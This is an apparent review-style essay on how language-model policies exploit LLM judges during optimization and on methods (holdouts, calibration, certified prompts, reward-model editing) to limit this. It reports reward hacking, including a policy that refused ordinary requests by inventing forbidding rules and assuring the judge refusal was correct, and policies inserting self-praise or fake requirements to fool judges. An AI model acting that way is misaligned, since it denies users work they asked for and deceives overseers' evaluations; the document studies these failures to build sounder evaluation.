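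Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a prompt scores 78% on the training cases and 77% on the holdout, the reply is 78%, which reveals only that the two scores roughly agree. If another prompt scores 85% on the training cases and 76% on the holdout, the reply might be 77%, and the budget falls by one. Normally, only prompts that overfit use up the budget.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single case can affect the replies. Changing one of the n holdout cases can multiply the probability of any sequence of replies by at most

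$$e^{2B/(\sigma n)}$$

where σ sets the amount of noise. With B = 10, σ = 0.01 and 10,000 cases, the factor is about 1.22, so the replies reveal very little about any one case. With 19 cases the exponent would be about 105, and the guarantee would be worthless.

Even a large reusable holdout eventually becomes unreliable. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the number of cases. *Climbing a shaky ladder* cites a similar limit for any efficient method that answers arbitrary adaptive questions, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard. The Ladder avoids this limit because it answers only one kind of question.

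Thresholdout and the Ladder protect the holdout score from overuse, but they don't correct grading errors. If an LLM judge grades the holdout, these methods give a better estimate of how that judge would grade new cases.

### Calibrating on trusted labels

Several recent methods attach a statistical guarantee to a judge's results. Each guarantee depends on an assumption about where the answers come from, which optimization may violate.

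Landesberg (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, uses trusted labels for about 5% of answers to fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected quality. Before applying the curve to a new policy, the team labels a small sample of that policy's answers and tests whether

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[Y - f(S)\right] = 0$$

where Y is the trusted label, S is the judge's score and f is the curve. If the average difference isn't zero, the team recalibrates with labels from the new policy or refuses to report its quality.

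Landesberg tested the method on 4,961 prompts and five policies, with GPT-5 supplying the trusted labels. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions without calibration, and about 95% of the time with calibration and an allowance for its uncertainty. The curve fitted to the base policy's answers also worked for three other policies. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose trusted labels averaged 0.31 below the converted scores, and the audit detected this failure.

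The original curve may stop being accurate once an optimizer adapts to the judge, but the audit can still detect this if it uses labels for the optimized policy's own answers. More labels let it detect smaller shifts. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 100 labels give a standard error of 0.03, enough to catch a shift of 0.1 reliably but not one of 0.03. An average can also hide errors that cancel, so Landesberg suggests checking ten score bands separately. Like any holdout, the audit labels become less useful if the optimizer learns the results. And if the labels come from another model, the audit will miss any error that model shares with the judge.

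### Certified prompts

Jawad and colleagues certify an upper limit on the share of attacks a judge misses. Their fixed-pool procedure found no prompt it could certify in 4 of 12 settings. A second procedure, CRISP, succeeded in all 12 by writing new prompts in response to earlier certification results. CRISP keeps the guarantee valid by accessing the holdout through Guess-and-Check, a reusable-holdout method.

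With a 20% limit on missed attacks, the method works as follows:

- It first calculates an upper confidence limit on the missed-attack rate from the training data. If that is 24%, it rejects the prompt without consulting the holdout.
- If the training limit is 17% and the holdout limit is 15%, it reports 17% and certifies the prompt. The search learns only that the holdout limit was lower.
- If the training limit is 12% and the holdout limit is 16%, it reports a rounded holdout estimate plus a safety margin and counts a failure. Each check and each failure makes later limits stricter, and the search stops when the allowance runs out.

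Jawad and colleagues redrew one dataset 50 times. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of the draws with a 20% limit and in all 50 with a 30% limit, and every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. The theory guaranteed this with only 90% probability. This caution can block more harmless texts than necessary. With a 10% limit and GPT-4o mini as the judge, CRISP's prompt let through only 58% of harmless texts on that dataset, while the fixed pool contained a certified prompt that let through 84%.

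The certificate still holds when an optimizer rewrites the judge's prompt, because the method was built for that. It no longer holds if an optimizer changes the inputs to get past the finished judge, or if the mix of attacks or the judge model changes. In a separate test with up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks, the CRISP prompt with the 10% limit let at most 7% of the attacks through, while the prompt from an ordinary optimizer let through 80% within 40 variants. That is encouraging, but 7% is only two of the 30 attacks, and a result that small is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%.

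### Limits on the effect of a known bias

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, limit how much an irrelevant change, such as new formatting, can move a judge's scores. They make such changes to a fixed set of answers, measure the effect, shrink the scores toward a common center and add random noise. If D is the original set, D′ is the set with one answer changed at random, and M gives the adjusted scores, the guarantee is

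$$\Pr\left(\lVert M(D) - M(D')\rVert > \tau\right) \le \delta$$

For four judges, the adjusted results kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

The theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum, so the noise isn't the source of this guarantee. The theorem requires the root-mean-square change in the scores to be below τ√(δ/2), or about 0.035 for τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. Shrinking the scores can always achieve that, but like any change of scale, it affects neither best-of-K selection nor GRPO's advantages.

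The guarantee does not hold for an optimizer that adapts to the judge. It covers random changes to a fixed set of answers, but the optimizer replaces those answers and looks for the change that raises its score the most. It covers unknown biases only if they are no larger than the measured ones. Feuer and colleagues also do not claim that the adjusted scores are accurate.

### A certificate that needs 100,000 pairs

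The certificate of Afrin and Shihab addresses selection directly. It limits the overstatement and regret of best-of-K for a panel of judges without assuming normal errors. For each of m prompts, a team samples two answers and compares the panel's score for each with two outside measures of quality. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the two answers' estimated errors under the first and second measure, the upper limit on the variance of the panel's error is

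$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_{1,i}\,\Delta_{2,i} \;+\; C_1 C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where C₁ and C₂ are the largest possible values of the differences. Taking both answers from the same prompt removes any offset that applies to the whole prompt. The second term allows for the chance that the sample understates the variance.

On grade-school math problems with 80 pairs, the second term was about 0.61, while the median estimate in the first term was 0.017. The certificate was valid in all 855 combinations tested, but only because every limit it gave on the error was as wide as the scoring scale and so ruled nothing out. The second term is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of pairs, so reducing it from 0.61 to 0.017 would take about 1,300 times as many pairs, or roughly 100,000.

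The certificate covers selection among any number of answers, as long as each comes from the same distribution as the certified pairs. Best-of-K from an unchanged policy meets that condition, but reinforcement learning changes the distribution, so a team would need a new sample from the updated policy to certify it.

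## Would a more accurate judge do better than guardrails?

Besides making fewer errors, a more accurate judge gives the optimizer better directions, which guardrails can't do.

### What guardrails can't supply

A guardrail can reject a change or shrink its reward, but it can't tell the optimizer which of two acceptable answers is better. In the example of best-of-K selection with normal errors, true quality has a variance of 1 and the judge's error has a variance of v. The average gain in true quality is then

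$$\frac{m_K}{\sqrt{1+v}}$$

where m_K is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. With 16 answers, m_K is 1.77. A judge with v = 0.25 gains 1.58, and a judge with v = 4 gains 0.79. The worse judge would need nearly 3,000 answers per prompt to match what the better one achieves with 16. A limit on the search only lowers m_K, so it can't close this gap.

Only better judgment can fix some of a judge's errors. Wahi describes a contract clause with an illegal initial term of 36 months, automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term and the renewal, but the judge marked it wrong for missing the semicolon. In another case, the agent and the human reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement, but gave different reasons. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. Wahi lists both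 kinds of failure as having no mechanical fix. An optimizer that follows such verdicts will make the agent better at checking punctuation and using stock phrases.

Many guardrails also rely on a judge. In the systems described so far, language models decide whether an answer violates a veto item, whether a patch generalizes and whether a held-out case passes. A more accurate model would strengthen all these checks.

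Experiments that change only the judge show how much a more accurate one can help. In the GSM8K runs by Ackermann and colleagues, an exact check beat the LLM judge by 8 to 15 points even when both had the best penalty. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the harm a single bias does. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on rubric scores from a 27-billion-parameter judge. In some runs, they added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for the answer itself. The table gives each policy's score on a test of the task it was trained for.

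| Judge used in training | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Favors particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Favors self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Favors a set format | 27.3 | No hacking appeared |
| Favors phrases of blessing | No hacking appeared | 43.2 |

Where the policy exploited the judge's bias, removing the bias improved results by 3 to 11 points. In four of the six cases, training with the biased judge left the policy worse than no training.

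The experimenters could remove the bias completely because they had added it themselves. A team with an ordinary judge has to find the judge's biases first, and the ones that policies exploit soonest may be the hardest to spot. In the instruction-following runs, policies began exploiting the bias toward favored words at step 116 and the bias toward self-praise at step 478. The favored words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was much more common in bad answers. A bias toward something that usually accompanies quality is hard to tell from good judgment until the policy starts producing that thing without the quality.

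### Six rounds of prompt repair

The easiest way to improve an LLM judge is to rewrite its instructions. Wahi tried this on the code-quality judge. In each round, the judge rated 54 code directories and a program compared its ratings with the reference scores. The prompt was then changed in response to the mismatches before the next round. The exact-match counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

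| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Cap on scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Cap on scores for code that leaves subscriptions open | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
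| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

The four rubric changes brought no improvement, and one of the judge's mistakes suggests why. The judge gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. It had noticed the relevant code but misjudged it, so an instruction to look more carefully would not have helped. The caps in rounds 3 and 5 had a similar weakness, because the judge itself had to recognize the defect and apply the cap.

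The last round kept the same rubric but changed the order of the output. A language model writes its text in sequence, so its reasons can influence the score only if it writes them first. Otherwise, they can only justify a score it has already chosen. Wahi concludes that the judge can ignore a rubric, which is only advice, but not a fixed output order.

The numbers are too small to carry much of that argument. Round 6 gained five directories on round 5, but round 5 was the worst of the series, and the gain over the baseline is only three. If the final prompt changed the result for exactly three directories, and each change was as likely to help as to hurt, all three would improve one time in eight. The fall in mean absolute error from 0.67 to 0.57 is somewhat better evidence. Most of the reference scores (39 of 54) also came from a model, and agreement had reached 80% on the small set used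 for tuning. (Wahi gives the size of that set as 15 in one place and 10 in another.)

Other results indicate that rubrics can improve a judge. *PromptOps*, which keeps revising a judge's prompt as reference feedback arrives, reports lower error than a fixed prompt in some configurations over runs of 500 turns. The judge also recovered after the experimenters shifted the distribution of scores. The paper does not claim its system is ready for production, and it leaves delayed, sparse or noisy feedback to future tests. Wahi's four failed rewrites are therefore weak evidence of a general limit on how much rubrics can improve judges, though they are good evidence about the one judge and the particular rewrites tested.

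Wahi also proposes splitting the judge into four roles. An Examiner lists facts about the code without scoring it, an Advocate argues for a high score, a Challenger argues for a low one, and an Adjudicator decides. A verified critical leak, for example, would limit the robustness score to 2. This moves a cap inside the judge, but a language model still decides whether there is a leak. Wahi has not tested the design and does not claim that it works.

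### Judges that reason

A more ambitious approach is to train the judge to reason at length before it gives a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges stay reliable when a policy optimizes against them. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model, here gpt-oss-120b, in place of human raters. This gold judge scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores.

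The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and scores, then underwent reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

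Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Its score from the training judge climbed toward the maximum of 9, while its score from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, but even the judge with 14 billion parameters did not prevent reward hacking. A KL penalty, which is a guardrail, did not prevent it either.

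With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. This score was the experiment's measure of true quality, and by that measure reasoning had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 answers from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, and all of them followed the same strategy. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, by inventing a rule that forbade them. It then added text assuring the judge that refusing was correct. The late gain therefore did not help anyone who wanted the task done. Some of the slower, earlier improvement may have been genuine, but the gold judge's score can't show whether it was.

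The strategy was hard to block with instructions. The gold judge's prompt already contained rules against manipulative answers, which had appeared in preliminary runs. Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at this pattern, but the gold judge still missed it. The strategy also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The other two policies did worse on this benchmark.

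The judges' measured accuracy barely predicted any of this. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's verdict on the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
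| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while a judge with agreement almost four points lower led to high scores. Two of the reasoning judges had nearly the same agreement, 85.9 and 86.0, but opposite results.

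The successful judges differed from the others in having imitated the gold judge's reasoning at length. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per answer gave better results than one that wrote 200, and one that wrote 43 led to more severe hacking. A plausible explanation is that imitation also passed on the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit the copy could exploit the original too. In that case, the high scores reflect an error shared by the training judge and the judge used to check it.

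The study can still support the case for accuracy in one respect, because the reasoning judges steered the policies toward what the gold judge rewarded, which was the stated aim of the judges' training. If careful human raters had supplied both the reasoning and the scores, judges that followed them as closely might have led to better answers. The experiment doesn't test that. Its gold judge was a capable recent model trained against prompt injection.

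Among judges that compare two answers, greater accuracy also went along with a more successful exploit. The reasoning version agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs and the non-reasoning version on 90.0%. The policy trained with the reasoning version scored 90.8% on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, again by manipulating the judge. For example, it added requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

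### Training the judge on known exploits

A team that knows how policies fool its judge can train the judge on examples. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a version containing one deliberate flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. The legal and policy pairs matched closely in length, so a judge could not succeed or fail on length alone. Eight reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs. Size was a poor guide to accuracy, since a model with 20 billion parameters (79.9%) did worse than one with 3 billion (82.8%). Results on some flaws were far below chance, and one model preferred the good answer in only 21% of pairs where the flaw was missing caveats.

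The usual remedy is to fine-tune the reward model on such pairs, mixed with ordinary preference data. HARVE instead edits the last layer. A reward model of this kind computes its score as the product of a weight vector w and a vector h that represents the answer. For each targeted flaw, the method takes pairs that fooled the model and averages the difference between the two answers' vectors. These averages span a set of directions that the model wrongly rewards. With P as the projection onto those directions, the new weights are

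$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

At α = 1, moving an answer along those directions no longer changes its score, and at higher values it lowers the score. The authors chose α separately for each model, between 1.1 and 2.5.

The table averages the results for the eight models. (The paper's text gives a gain of 21.1 points on the targeted flaws, less than its own results table implies.)

| Version of the reward model | Targeted flaws | Other flaws |
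|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3% | 79.9% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 69.6% | 82.1% |
| Edited weights | 86.2% | 80.9% |

Editing improved the models' performance on the targeted flaws but hardly changed their average on the others. As with a list of hard checks, then, someone must first discover the exploit, and the policy may then move to another, as it did in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. These tests use fixed pairs, so they don't measure how a policy would respond to the edit. The method also requires access to the weights of a model that gives a single numerical score, so it can't be used on a general language model prompted through a commercial service.

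Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to do without a list. Their reward model computes each score as a sum of non-negative factors, and training discourages it from using many. Factors such as length or style are meant to drop out because they explain human preferences less consistently than substance does. They report less over-optimization than with standard reward models. The design would do little against a cue that raters consistently reward, since that cue would look like a genuine preference.

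### Updating the judge as the policy changes

A fixed judge becomes less reliable as the policy starts writing answers unlike those in the judge's training data. Collecting new human ratings throughout training would address this, but it is expensive. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method, R2M, in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Its judge, a reward model, receives the policy's internal representation of each answer along with the text. After each policy update, the system takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to every prompt and adjusts a small part of the reward model, treating the higher-scoring answer as preferred.

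The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% when it was trained with one policy and to 78.6% with another. The policies also improved. The table shows GRPO results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval 2 and for a smaller model that summarized forum posts.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate, chat | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 29.5% | 75.2% |
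| Further training on labeled pairs before the run | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Scoring layer updated during the run | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 35.6% | 81.0% |

In a related test, replacing the policy's internal representation with random noise removed the benefit, so the information in it seems to matter. The policies trained with R2M also moved further from their starting point without a measured loss of quality. A more accurate judge may therefore let a team relax its search limits.

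However, R2M gets no new information about true quality, because its training pairs come from the reward model's own scores. If an exploit gets the highest score in a group, the update labels it as the preferred answer and trains the reward model to favor it more. The method could work well while the judge ranks the extremes correctly, but fail badly once a policy has found an exploit. The chat benchmarks can't rule out this failure, because LLM judges score them. Given the study of reasoning judges, a higher win rate from an LLM judge is weak evidence that a policy has stopped exploiting such judges.

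### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Teams usually choose a judge by its correlation or agreement with reference labels. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that these measures can be poor guides to how well a judge picks the best answer. In its audit of 5,000 prompts, which Afrin and Shihab cite, GPT-5 rated four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100, and the system kept the one with the highest score.

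The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over the whole dataset. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. The judge picked the best of four answers for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice.

The explanation lies in what varies. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation combines agreement about prompts with agreement about answers to the same prompt:

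$$r = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

The measured correlation within a prompt was 0.27, so the second term contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. A judge that ranked the answers to each prompt at random, but rated prompts as GPT-5 did, would still have a correlation of about 0.41.

The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. In a test on 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare two answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. These pairs included 500 easy ones, which raised the overall figures, and Landesberg found that the benefit did not always carry over to choosing among four answers on a fixed budget. In reinforcement learning experiments with reasoning judges, comparisons also made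 training take about six times as long, because the judge had to compare every answer in a group with every other.

A high correlation within prompts would still not guarantee a good result under strong optimization. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, every ordinary answer has a quality of 0.9, and the judge scores all of them correctly. One answer in 10,000 is an exploit with a quality of 0, which the judge scores 1. The judge's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers is only 0.0001, but an optimizer with no limit on its search will end up writing only exploits, and the quality of its answers will fall from 0.9 to 0. Making the exploit rarer can bring the average error arbitrarily close to zero, but the outcome will be the same as long as the optimizer can still find the exploit.

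With a KL penalty, the result depends on the penalty's coefficient, β. The exploit scores only 0.1 more than an ordinary answer, so at β = 0.1 the best policy under the penalty multiplies the exploit's odds relative to an ordinary answer by e, and the exploit makes up about 0.03% of the output. At β = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000 and the exploit makes up 69%. The same judge is nearly harmless at the first setting and disastrous at the second, so its average error can't be used to predict the result without knowledge of the search.

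This is also why, in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, training exploited the more accurate of two related judges more often. A better accuracy test would use answers from a policy already optimized against the judge, compare answers to the same prompt, and have people grade a sample of the answers the judge scored highest. A judge that passes that test offers much more protection than one with a high score on a standard benchmark, at least until a stronger policy finds an error the test missed.

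### What an equal-cost comparison would need

The comparison by Ackermann and colleagues comes closest to showing whether a team with a limited budget should spend more on the judge or on guardrails. A small judge with a gradient penalty matched a larger judge without one in about the same running time. The comparison covers one small policy on grade-school mathematics, and it leaves out the cost of developing the two judges and of tuning the penalty.

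Many guardrails, such as a reward cap, a parser or a canary case, take almost no compute to run, so every version in a fair comparison should include them. The real trade-offs are among expensive items such as larger judges, longer reasoning, panels and human labels. In the study of reasoning judges, hosting the judge took four machines with eight GPUs each, as many as training the policy, for about 120 hours, or roughly 3,800 GPU-hours for the judge alone.

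A judge that writes 980 tokens of reasoning uses about as much output as 23 judges that write 43 tokens each. At the correlation Kohli measured between models, those 23 would be equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges, and repeated verdicts from a single model would probably be equivalent to fewer. Long reasoning may therefore be a better use of the same budget. Human labels might be better than either, because they can reveal an error that all the models share.

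An informative experiment would divide the same total of computing time and human labels in several ways. One version would put it toward a more accurate judge, another would keep a judge that needs less of both and use the rest for a panel, extra tuning of the search limit and frequent human audits, and others would split it between the two approaches. All would start from the same policy and use the same prompts, with enough repeated runs to measure chance variation. The experimenters would set the rule for stopping each run in advance, since comparing only the final checkpoints can exaggerate the value of a method that merely delays a collapse.

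The experiment would have to measure true quality by checking against exact answers or by asking people who don't know which version produced an answer. Otherwise, it could repeat the result with gpt-oss-120b, where a policy that refused to do the work got the highest scores. It should also include hard prompts and long runs, because a short run on easy prompts would make both the judge and the guardrails look better than they are. Exploits appeared mostly on hard problems in one study and only after hundreds of steps in another.
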